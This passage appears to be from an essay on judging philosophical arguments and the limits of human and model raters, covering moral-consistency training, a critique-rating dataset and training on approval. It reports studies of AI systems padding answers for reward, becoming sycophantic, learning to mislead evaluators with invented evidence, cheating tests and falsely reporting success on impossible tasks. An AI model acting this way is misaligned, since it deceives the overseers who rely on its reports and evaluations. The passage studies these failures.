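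Cantor had independent support. He counted two collections as equal in size if their members can be paired off, and from this definition he proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers, a result nobody had built into the definition. The definition clearly required him to give up Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part, at least for infinite collections. There is also a good explanation of why the principle seems obvious. It is true of every finite collection, and people have never counted any other kind.

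In an essay written in about 1785, Jeremy Bentham concluded that the law should not punish sex between men, a view that most of his contemporaries would have found abhorrent. He relied on a principle he applied to all criminal law, that punishment is justified only if it prevents greater harm. He considered the alleged harms, including a fall in population, and rejected them. He attributed the hostility to antipathy, which people feel whether or not anyone gets hurt. The essay remained unpublished until 1978, and few moral philosophers would now dispute its conclusion. But people remember such successes more readily than failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often accepting an odd consequence turns out to be right.

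An explanation of the mistaken intuition is the easiest of these supports to fake, because almost anyone can think of a psychological story. Ichikawa (2009), in *Explaining Away Intuitions*, requires at least that the psychological claim be true, that it predict the intuition, and that it not depend on the intuition being correct. He thinks many attempts fail. John Hawthorne, for example, suggested that we wrongly deny that people know certain "either-or" statements because the statements are useless to them. They believe such a statement only because they believe one half, and would give it up if they learned that half was false. But "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii or Rhode Island" is just as useless to someone who knows he was born in Hawaii, and that person obviously knows the either-or statement too.

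The same kind of test applies to the drunk driver. Suppose the bullet-biting author says that we blame him only because we are angry about the pedestrian's death. If so, we would also blame the driver whose drink was spiked, since the pedestrian dies in that case too. Most people presumably would not, so the explanation fails.

A missing explanation does not refute the view, though, and Ichikawa thinks philosophers need to give one less often than they suppose. The fact that the consequence still feels wrong is not an objection either. According to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have solved a paradox often still find the false statement intuitive.

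### Checking a draft

The editor can begin by writing, next to each main claim, something the claim rules out. The original passage about blame rules out that a person who cannot respond to reasons acts freely. The emptied version rules out nothing. The hedged version rules out only that exceptions are common, and the editor should ask the author what the exceptions are.

If the length of this list affects the score, authors will pad it. "Stones never deserve blame" rules out a view, but one that nobody holds. Chen and colleagues saw similar padding when they rewarded their model for the number of correct facts as well as for precision. Compared with training on precision alone, supported facts per answer rose from 30.0 to 38.3 and precision from 70% to 75%. But a model judge preferred the answers to those of the untrained model only 37% of the time, down from 44%, because they contained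 more general statements that were barely relevant to the question. In an early run, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is said he is an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. Replacing the reward for the number of correct facts with one for answers that a judge preferred to the untrained model's raised the preference rate to 54%.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models rewarded for covering the points on a grading checklist. On one set of medical questions, a model trained this way beat its untrained version only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the figure rose to 68.0%. The philosophical equivalent is to count an exclusion only if the editor can name a real person who would dispute it or a published position that conflicts with it, since an author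 could otherwise invent an opponent.

Next, the editor should count the intuitions that the view overrides, and note for each whether the author gives independent support for overriding it, acknowledges the drawback and explains the mistake. The number alone means little, since an author can split one intuition into ten similar cases. The editor should draw up the list without relying on the draft, because an author can lower the count by leaving out awkward cases. The wording of each case also matters, since "an incapacitated motorist" sounds easier to excuse than "a drunk driver". In *Biting the bullet*, Herok (2023) denies that ethicists use intuitions as evidence. If he is right, the count doesn't measure the evidence against the view, but readers can still use the list to see what they would have to accept.

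When a view has gone through several drafts, the editor can list what an earlier draft ruled out and a later one allows. Popper required the replacement for a refuted theory to be more testable than the original, and *Karl Popper on the Web* explains his term "immunizing stratagem" as a change that makes a theory less testable. This rule is too strict for philosophy, because sometimes the arguments support only a weaker claim. But in an honest qualification, the author states the exception. "People deserve blame for harm they cause freely, unless someone threatened their lives" still gives a definite answer in most cases, which it would not if "other things being equal" replaced the exception. Authors can get round this check by starting with a draft too weak to rule anything out. They can also keep a sentence and redefine a term in it. If "can respond to reasons" comes to mean "has a working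 brain", the wording of the principle stays the same, so the editor has to compare definitions as well.

Finally, the editor can ask every draft for a verdict on the same cases, chosen before reading any of them. For the passages above the result would look like this:

| Version | Driver who drank, knowing he would drive | Driver whose drink a stranger spiked | Sober driver reading a text message |
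|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Contradictory | Contradictory | Blame |
| Hedged | Possibly some blame | Possibly some blame | Probably blame |
| Emptied | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Bullet-biting | No blame | No blame | Blame |
| Tracing | Blame | No blame | Blame |

The bullet-biting version gives a clear answer in every case, so the test reveals its weakness only if the editor has also recorded what people ordinarily think about each driver. "No answer" can be reasonable if the author explains why the question has none, but a whole row of "no answer" is not.

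A model that knows the cases in advance can give the popular verdict on each, whether or not its principle implies that verdict. The editor should keep some cases secret from the model and have two readers work out the verdicts from the text alone. If the readers disagree, the draft has not settled the case. Asking the model is less reliable, because it may adjust its answer to suit the person asking. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes language models that became more decisive but also more pliable after training on moral arguments they had scored themselves.

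## Testing consistency and good judgment separately

Suppose a model condemns a lie when the prompt mentions the truthful option first, but excuses the same lie when the order is reversed. The model has made a mistake, and we can tell without knowing which verdict is right. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, compare this to calculating that 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. They simulated 48,000 conversations about moral dilemmas with four leading models. Reversing the order of the same two considerations changed the verdict in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model.

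Inconsistency reveals bad judgment, but a model can be consistent and still judge badly. For example, a model that always recommended the action with the longer description would give the same verdict whichever action was described first. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, by Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet of Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which training improved consistency without improving judgment.

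### Training a model on its own verdicts

The researchers expected that a model would judge better if it learned to argue better. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma-4 with 4.5 billion effective parameters. For training material, a larger Gemma model extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into logical statements. One typical dilemma, whether a man may steal bread for a starving child, sets compassion against obedience to the law.

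A logic solver then checked that each duty was compatible with the facts of the story but that no action could satisfy both duties. This left 156 dilemmas. Without the check, the model could have earned high scores by proposing easy compromises. The solver could not check whether the logical statements matched the novel or determine which duty mattered more.

The model had to argue each dilemma from five ethical perspectives: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. That made 780 prompts. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders, 56 comparisons in total. If swapping two answers reversed its preference, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical formula turned the results into a strength s for each answer, and a length penalty gave the reward:

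reward = s − 0.3 × (length − average length) / standard deviation of length

An answer one standard deviation longer than its group's average lost 0.3 points. Training made an answer more likely if its reward exceeded the average of the other seven answers in its group, and less likely if it fell short. Because the penalty depended on length relative to the group, it could not stop all eight answers from growing together, and the average answer grew from 780 words to 1,078.

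In the main run, the training signal applied only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning the model wrote before it. Two ablation runs each changed one part of this design. One also applied the signal to the reasoning, and the other used machine-written dilemmas instead of dilemmas from novels.

The judge was reasonably good at the start. The researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that other people had rated. When it preferred the same argument whichever one it saw first, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time. However, no human rated the trained model's arguments.

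### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

The researchers tested the model on three benchmarks it had not trained on. The first, MoralChoice, comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). It includes 680 ambiguous situations, such as deciding whether to tell a white lie, each with two possible actions that a tester can list in either order.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, which uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. It measures how often a model answers indirectly and how often it accepts the user's framing without question. In a later version, the model also reads each conflict from the other party's perspective. If it tells each party that they are not at fault, it is siding with whoever is narrating.

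MORABLES (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 709 fables. For each one, a model has to choose the right moral from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her to be grateful that he didn't bite off her head. The correct moral is that one should expect no reward for serving the wicked.

The table also gives results for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt. The researchers either picked the examples to counter the model's faults or drew them at random.

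| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, four chosen examples | Untrained, four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with order (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Indirect answers | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Sides with the narrator both times | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable test | No comparable test |

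Training more than halved the verdicts that depended on order. The model also recognized ambiguity slightly more often after training, so it did not achieve this by overlooking moral conflict. But it sided with the narrator almost as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often and did worse on the fables.

Each model scored its own answers for indirectness and for accepting the user's framing. A larger Gemma model rescored them and found changes in the same directions, but it classified over 50% of answers as accepting the user's framing, both before and after training. The direction of these two changes is therefore much more certain than their size.

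The researchers ran each version of the training only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between repeats. Still, the same pattern appeared in all three runs. Both ablations made verdicts about as stable as the main run did, and the resulting models sided with the narrator more often than the main run's model, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points. Training the reasoning as well recovered part of the loss on the fables, but the model accepted the user's framing even more often.

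A possible explanation is that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the most readily available premises, which are those in the user's question. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a longboarder who had nearly been hit by a car and asked how to become more fearless. A model can give a firm answer straight away by offering tips. To challenge the question, it would first have to recognize that the fear might be protecting the person. The researchers have not tested this explanation, but it fits the effect of the worked examples, which made the model very direct and much more accepting of the user's framing.

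The worked examples also show that this kind of consistency is easy to produce. Four random examples stabilized the verdicts more than a training run that took about 24 hours on 32 chips. The chosen examples did reduce siding with the narrator, but they also raised the number of clear-cut cases that the untrained model labeled impossible to resolve, from five to 32 out of 587.

Even the gain in consistency was limited to the rewarded task. When the trained model judged pairs of human-written arguments, swapping their order reversed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training. Counting both reversals and explicit ties, it left 47.3% of pairs undecided, up from 33.5%. On pairs that both versions could decide, it agreed with the human ratings as often as before. An editor who finds that a model gives consistent verdicts when writing its own arguments therefore still has to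 test how it judges other people's.

### Why the model became decisive

The pressure to avoid contradictions in the previous section favoured hedging, but this reward discouraged it. On its second pass through the dilemmas, the model used "must" and "should" 24–49% more often than on its first, depending on the ethical perspective, though partly because its answers were longer. It used "because" less often and made fewer concessions beginning with "though" or "even if". In an early answer about an execution, the model wrote that a being with dignity has unconditional worth because it is a rational agent. In a later one, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

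The new style appeared under all five perspectives, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer even in the Kantian answers, so the style was not a new moral doctrine. The model trained on machine-written dilemmas picked up most of the same habits, which means the novels were not the source. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured.

The instructions probably explain much of this. They called for a clear recommendation from the model, and the solver had removed the dilemmas that allowed a compromise. One of the judge's criteria, in a group called "dialectic", was whether an argument helped resolve the issue. The judge's overall ranking of the answers correlated 0.94 with its ranking on that group, compared with 0.68 for logic. An answer that weighed both duties carefully and left the question open would have been at a disadvantage.

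Other judges reward caution. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in datasets that developers use to train models on human preferences. The preferred replies contained more indirect language and emotional validation than the rejected ones. People who ask about their own lives may welcome a gentle answer, while a judge comparing two solutions to a dilemma wants a solution. The judge's instructions would also affect style. Asking which defence of compatibilism resolves the free will debate would encourage phrases like "we must conclude", while asking which contains fewer errors would encourage "in some sense". The DeepMind researchers did not vary the instructions, so nobody knows how much of the style would disappear with different ones.

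### Which tests measure judgment

The benchmarks are disputable measures of moral judgment. A reader can identify the moral of a fable and still think it bad advice, so a lower score may reflect worse reading rather than worse judgment. Models may also remember famous fables from their training data. Accepting a user's framing is often reasonable, and Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, caution against treating one Reddit community's verdicts as moral truth. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judgment did not improve along with consistency than that judgment got worse.

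The test for siding with the narrator is a test of consistency. It is more informative than reordering because it changes who tells the story, so a model that merely agrees with the person asking will fail it. But a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score, so a tester has to count both wrongly excusing people and wrongly blaming them. Cheng and colleagues found a milder tendency to blame in Gemini 1.5 Flash. Of the eight models they tested for yes-or-no verdicts, it was the least likely to excuse people whom Reddit users had blamed (18%), but also the most likely to blame people whom they had cleared (47%).

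Pressure for consistency can sometimes improve judgment. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm that labels about a thousand moral claims as true or false. It looks for labels that a model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. This raised one small Llama model's agreement with human labels from 65% to 86% on everyday moral questions, but only from 52% to 60% on comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant.

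Fitting a thousand labels into one pattern is much harder than giving the same verdict after two options are swapped. The method also works only if the model has already learned the relevant concept well. On a disputed philosophical question, the most coherent pattern might just be the conventional opinion. Alizadeh and colleagues could tell the labels had improved only because they compared them with human labels the algorithm had not used.

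So anyone who tests consistency needs a separate test of judgment, and should not average the two scores. If someone had averaged the percentage of good results across the five measures in the table, the score would have risen from 73 to 78 after training, even though the model accepted more of the users' framing and misread more fables.

For the drafts about blame, the editor could first ask the model about the drunk driver with the options in both orders, then have the driver's brother tell the story, and then the pedestrian's sister. Another version could include a dubious premise, such as "since drunk people are never responsible for anything", to see whether the model challenges it. Tennant and colleagues also add relevant facts that should change the advice, which catches a model that is consistent only because it ignores new information. In the driver's case, the editor could reveal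 that a stranger had spiked his drink.

These variations show whether the model responds to the right things, but not whether its verdicts are good. To test the verdicts, the editor needs cases on which philosophers with opposing theories agree. For example, most would probably accept that a driver whose drink was spiked deserves less blame than one who chose to get drunk. Unfamiliar cases are best, since a model can imitate sound moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) attributes this worry to Julia Haas and colleagues, who call it the facsimile problem.

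The editor should run all these tests on the version of the model that will do the work. Klem and Peters found that DeepSeek sided with both narrators in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface, but in only 43.0% on the public chat website. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher on the website than through the programming interface.

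## Using expert and model ratings of arguments

Most of the measures described so far depend on another proxy, a judge's approval. A logic program can find a contradiction, but a reader has to decide whether an author has good reasons for accepting an implausible conclusion, whether an objection succeeds and whether an idea is new. Even in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment with counterexamples, a model judged which ones were valid, so its mistakes became errors in the measure.

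An author who optimizes for judges' approval can win it with anything they happen to like. The damage this does depends partly on how good the judges were to begin with.

### Rating an argument in its context

The dataset by Cooper and colleagues, which they dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to find out. Each critique in it responds to a text defending some position, in fields such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters scored them from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, chiefly these:

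- centrality: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: what proportion of the critique is true
- clarity: how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means

They also gave each critique an overall score, starting from centrality times strength. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that completely refutes X lowers the probability of Z to 50%, a loss of one third. A rater can score this as a complete refutation (strength 1) of a claim with centrality 1/3, or as a partial refutation (strength 1/3) of the whole argument (centrality 1). The product is 1/3 either way, so raters do not need to agree on which description is right.

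A critique's strength also depends on what the position already takes into account. If someone recommends a policy because it has a certain advantage, the reply that policies can have downsides deserves a score of zero, since anyone making the recommendation knows that. The raters call such a point "priced in". But the same reply would be a real objection to the claim that we should adopt *every* policy with that advantage. Arguments should therefore be rated in context, because the more background a text supplies, the less the raters have to guess about what its author already knew.

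Raters sometimes still have to guess how much weight to give debates outside the text. One text in the dataset claims that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique replies that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find this view compelling, but philosophers have raised serious problems for it, and the raters did not always agree on how much that outside debate should count. An editor can reduce this difficulty by asking authors to list the objections they already know.

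The rubric blocks some easy ways of scoring well. For instance, a critique gets no credit for strength by pointing out that most philosophers disagree with the position. But several of the scores would make bad targets on their own. A critique that claims very little can get full marks for correctness, which rewards hedging. Adding failed objections usually leaves the product of centrality and strength unchanged, so a model trained on the product alone could list 20 objections to raise the chance that one succeeds. The overall score can penalize both hedging and long lists of objections, but it leaves the most to the rater's discretion.

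### A bad critique that a model praised

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who rejects morality altogether could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. A better critique is that the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, implies the moral claim that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

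Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9 and called it insightful. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the premise describes a belief but concluded that the premise also contains a hidden moral claim. This was one of the model's largest errors in the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical kind of error, because the model reached its verdict with little reasoning. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

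An editor who trusted this verdict once would keep one bad critique, but training a model against the same judge could do more harm because the objection is easy to reuse. Whenever a premise mentioned a moral belief, the model could earn a high score by replying that the premise already contains an "ought".

### How closely experts and models agree

To compare judges, the researchers calculated a loss, which is zero if two judges give identical scores. For any reasonably clear critique, it is

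0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

where each term stands for the absolute difference between the two judges' scores. Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing, and the single-issue score records whether the critique sticks to one point.

Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques, and Oesterheld's ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings. GPT-5, the best model they tested, had a loss of 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other experts had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques that they and Cooper had both rated, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. GPT-5's loss was therefore about 30–50% higher than those of Cooper's colleagues.

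The team then studied how much of the disagreement would remain after discussion. Four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. Their initial ratings had average losses of 0.081 to 0.127 against the group's final average. Their final ratings had losses of 0.058 to 0.069, while GPT-5's ratings had a loss of 0.169. The comparison slightly favors the humans because their own scores are part of the average.

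Some of this improvement may not have required discussion. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings, and rechecking alone reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best model judges' ratings as she did this, but they seemed to help little beyond what a second look did. An editor who can't assemble a panel can at least ask a reader to rate the same drafts again a week later.

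Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations of the text implausible. Another concerned the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to say only the second is unfree to walk. Its overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling the raters found the comparison. The third concerned a proposal to relocate households so that every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The critique appeals to a right to choose where one lives, and the raters disagreed about whether the proposal already accounted for this right. However, raters who held opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was true came to agree closely on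 how strong the critique was. This supports the idea that people can judge arguments more consistently than conclusions.

Experts in other studies have agreed much less. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. Cooper's raters had a detailed rubric and sometimes spent more than 30 minutes on one critique, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. They were also a small group of collaborators who may share assumptions. Developers often don't check agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found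 no agreement figures in the methods sections of most major papers on training with human feedback.

The models in Cooper's comparison date from 2025 or earlier. A successor called LMCA, which Epoch AI attributes to a team at Redwood Research, contains 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings. It scores models by how well their overall ratings correlate with the experts' average, and its creators estimate that the best achievable correlation is about 0.85. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog combines LMCA with two other benchmarks into a Conceptual Reasoning Index for tracking newer models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports a 2026 result on a different set of arguments, in which a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters had rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.47 with three experts. The experts' correlations with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, so the model agreed with them about as well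 as they agreed among themselves. However, a correlation of 0.45 means that two judges order more than a quarter of pairs differently (if there are no ties).

All these figures describe work that nobody had trained or selected to please the human raters. Agreement between raters also can't reveal mistakes they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.75, so three quarters of the variation in each rater's scores is common to both. If the common part reflects only quality, then quality accounts for 75% of a top-scoring draft's lead, by the rule from Gao and colleagues described earlier. If a third of the common part is instead a shared bias toward confident prose, quality accounts for only 50%, even though the raters agree just as well. Averaging over many raters would raise these shares to 100% and 67%, because it removes only the errors that raters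 don't share.

### Which errors survive training on approval

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why such shared errors matter so much in training. They discuss plans to have AI systems research how to make later systems safe. Much of this research consists of tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is least likely to find them.

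Philosophical questions fit this description at least as well. In much of science, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed, but philosophers can look for such errors only through further argument, which the same kinds of readers assess.

An invented example shows how much the argument establishes. A model writes 100 drafts, 30 of which contain a serious fault. Reviewers catch 20 of the faulty drafts and accept the other 80 drafts, of which 10 (12.5%) are faulty. Developers then train the model on the reviewers' verdicts, and the reviewers catch only two faulty drafts in the next 100.

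If training really repaired the other 18 drafts, ten of the 98 drafts that reviewers now accept are faulty, or 10.2%. Nearly all the remaining faults are invisible to reviewers, as Bowkis and colleagues predict, but the accepted work has improved slightly. If training repaired only nine and taught the model to disguise the faults in the other nine, 19 of the 98 accepted drafts are faulty, or 19.4%. In both cases, the reviewers see the same drop from 20 rejections to two. Disguising as few as three of the 18 faults would make the accepted work worse than before.

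So the concentration of errors is not enough to show that training on approval does harm. Whether it does depends on how often the training disguises faults instead of repairing them. An editor can estimate this by having readers slowly and carefully look for faults in a sample of *accepted* drafts from before and after the training.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining evidence. Ten papers that support the same conclusion may share an assumption, and all fail if it is false. A shared assumption is more likely if one model wrote all ten. Ten machine-written defences of compatibilism, each approved by referees, would provide little more evidence than one if they all assumed that responding to reasons is enough for control over one's actions.

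### Evidence that approval can rise without correctness

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In another task, a similar-sized model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one.

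Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but hardly changed how often the models were right. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41–47% to 65–70% on the reading questions and from 30% to 48% on programs. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, so neither coherence nor approval showed that the answers had improved.

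However, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found serious flaws in the set-up (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). In the reading task, the reward model was never given the text that the questions were about, so it could not check answers and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model was given an extract too short to answer 86–88% of the questions. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose.

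They repeated only one of the three versions of the experiment and used no human evaluators, so they have not shown that people would no longer be misled. They also don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's team replies, in the LessWrong version of *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, that withholding the text was realistic because people with little time can't check long sources either. But the team's own evaluators had the text, though only for three minutes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training against a judge that cannot check the answers than about RLHF in general.

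Judges of philosophy can check only part of an argument. A reader of a defence of compatibilism has the whole argument and can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but cannot look up whether the disputed premises are true. So if approval of philosophical arguments rises without the arguments becoming more correct, one likely reason is that they use weak premises that sound plausible.

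*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can bias a reward and so make a model more likely to agree with its users. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from 2026 on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. Developers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. They have no such knowledge to check a model's report that it has answered an objection to compatibilism.

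### Whether better judges would be enough

Judges are improving too. GPT-5 was much better than earlier models at ranking critiques of the same position, with an error of 0.080, compared with 0.148 for Claude 3 Opus from 2024 and 0.173 for random ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* adds that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning. But giving a judge more computing time to reason does not reliably improve it. In Cooper's comparisons, models with an extended "thinking" mode did about as well as the same models without it. The researchers suspect that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill does not carry over.

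Bowkis and colleagues accept that careful selection of raters, better interfaces and structured discussion can help, but expect these not to be enough because human judgement is limited. A more ambitious approach is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones. For the defence of compatibilism, one reader could check whether the conclusion follows and another whether the author describes opposing views fairly. A third would still have to decide whether responding to reasons is enough for control, which is about as hard as the original question. Bowkis and colleagues think division is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often this is true.

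How an editor uses a better judge matters as much as how good the judge is. In the invented example with 19 faulty drafts among 98, a new reader who caught ten of them would leave nine among 88, about the same share as if training had repaired everything. The new reader can help in this way because nobody has optimized the drafts for that reader. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests using such judges to develop reward models, but training would then reward the errors that a new judge misses. Each round of training could still bring progress, as long as it repaired many more faults than it disguised.

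### How philosophers rate AI-written philosophy

People should rate models' philosophy highly if it is good, but also if the models have learned to win approval. The results of *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, a three-year study by Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), fit both explanations and can't distinguish between them. Sixteen philosophy students and scholars used a five-point scale to rate anonymous answers to philosophical questions, some written by philosophy professors and the others by a GPT model.

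| Year | Model | Average score, model | Average score, professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six criteria, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). Yet in interviews, the same raters insisted that AI lacked originality and real understanding. Meng and colleagues suggest that the criteria, which the raters had designed themselves, may miss what philosophers value most. Alternatively, the raters may have been prejudiced against AI and judged its work more fairly when they did not know who had written it.

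These numbers deserve little weight. Nine of the 16 raters were students when the study began, and only four were professors. Some dropped out, and the paper is inconsistent about how many remained in 2025. It reports no significance tests and says that data analysis is ongoing. It also includes a chart of completion times for humans working with AI, a condition missing from its description of the method. The comparison is uneven because the model answered every question each year, while each of the 11 professors answered only one. The professors' average therefore comes from very few answers, and the questions they answered may have been easier or harder than the full set.

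Cooper's team found that the model-written critiques in their dataset were disproportionately weak. This does not contradict Meng's result, since writing a clear answer to a general question is a different task from finding the flaw in a particular argument. The models also differed, and Cooper's team had deliberately included critiques that were hard for model judges to assess. But Cooper's raters also followed rules that gave no credit for empty generalities, which could lower the scores of fluent answers. Meng's participants could test this by rating the 2025 answers again under Cooper's rubric, with time to look for a specific fault in each.

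## Keeping jargon, formalism and obscurity out of the score

Judges can find mistakes only in arguments they understand, so an author can sometimes win approval by being hard to follow. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber observes that readers all too often judge a text profound because they have failed to grasp it. On his account, readers who trust an author expect a difficult passage to make sense, and may take their failure to find any as a sign of depth. Their praise gives others a reason to expect depth too. Sperber argues that admiration can grow out of control in this way across a whole community.

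Readers can also mistake difficulty for expertise, because mathematicians and lawyers do write things that outsiders can't follow. Until language models could write difficult prose on request, it was some evidence that its author had mastered a subject.

Obscurity also makes objections harder to raise. Suppose a draft on blame contains the sentence "Culpability supervenes on diachronically extended reasons-responsiveness." In plain words, two people who have responded to reasons in the same way over time are equally to blame. A reader of the plain version can quickly think of an objection. Two equally drunk drivers set off for home, and one kills a pedestrian while the other meets nobody. Many people blame the first driver more. A critic of the original sentence has to translate it before thinking of this case, and the author can still reply that the critic has misunderstood.

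The effort of working out what a text means can bias a reader. The philosopher G. A. Cohen read a great deal of French Marxism in his twenties. He later recalled that when he managed to extract a meaning, he overestimated its importance because he had worked so hard to find it.

Trusting a difficult author is sometimes reasonable. Students who struggle with Kant have good reason to keep going because generations of readers have found the effort worthwhile, but a draft that a model has just written has no such record.

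### Experiments with human readers

In the simplest experiment on this, *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, mostly master's. Each read two real abstracts, one about food sharing in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson chose one of the two at random and added a sentence introducing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned anything the symbols could stand for.

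Participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and the 31 from other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. The 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

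Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and a referee with a month to read a paper should do better. But an editor sorting a thousand drafts reads at something like the participants' speed. Eriksson also cautions that mathematical training may not be what protected the scientists, since they differed from the other participants in other ways too. He cites a similar result from a 2008 study, in which Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse.

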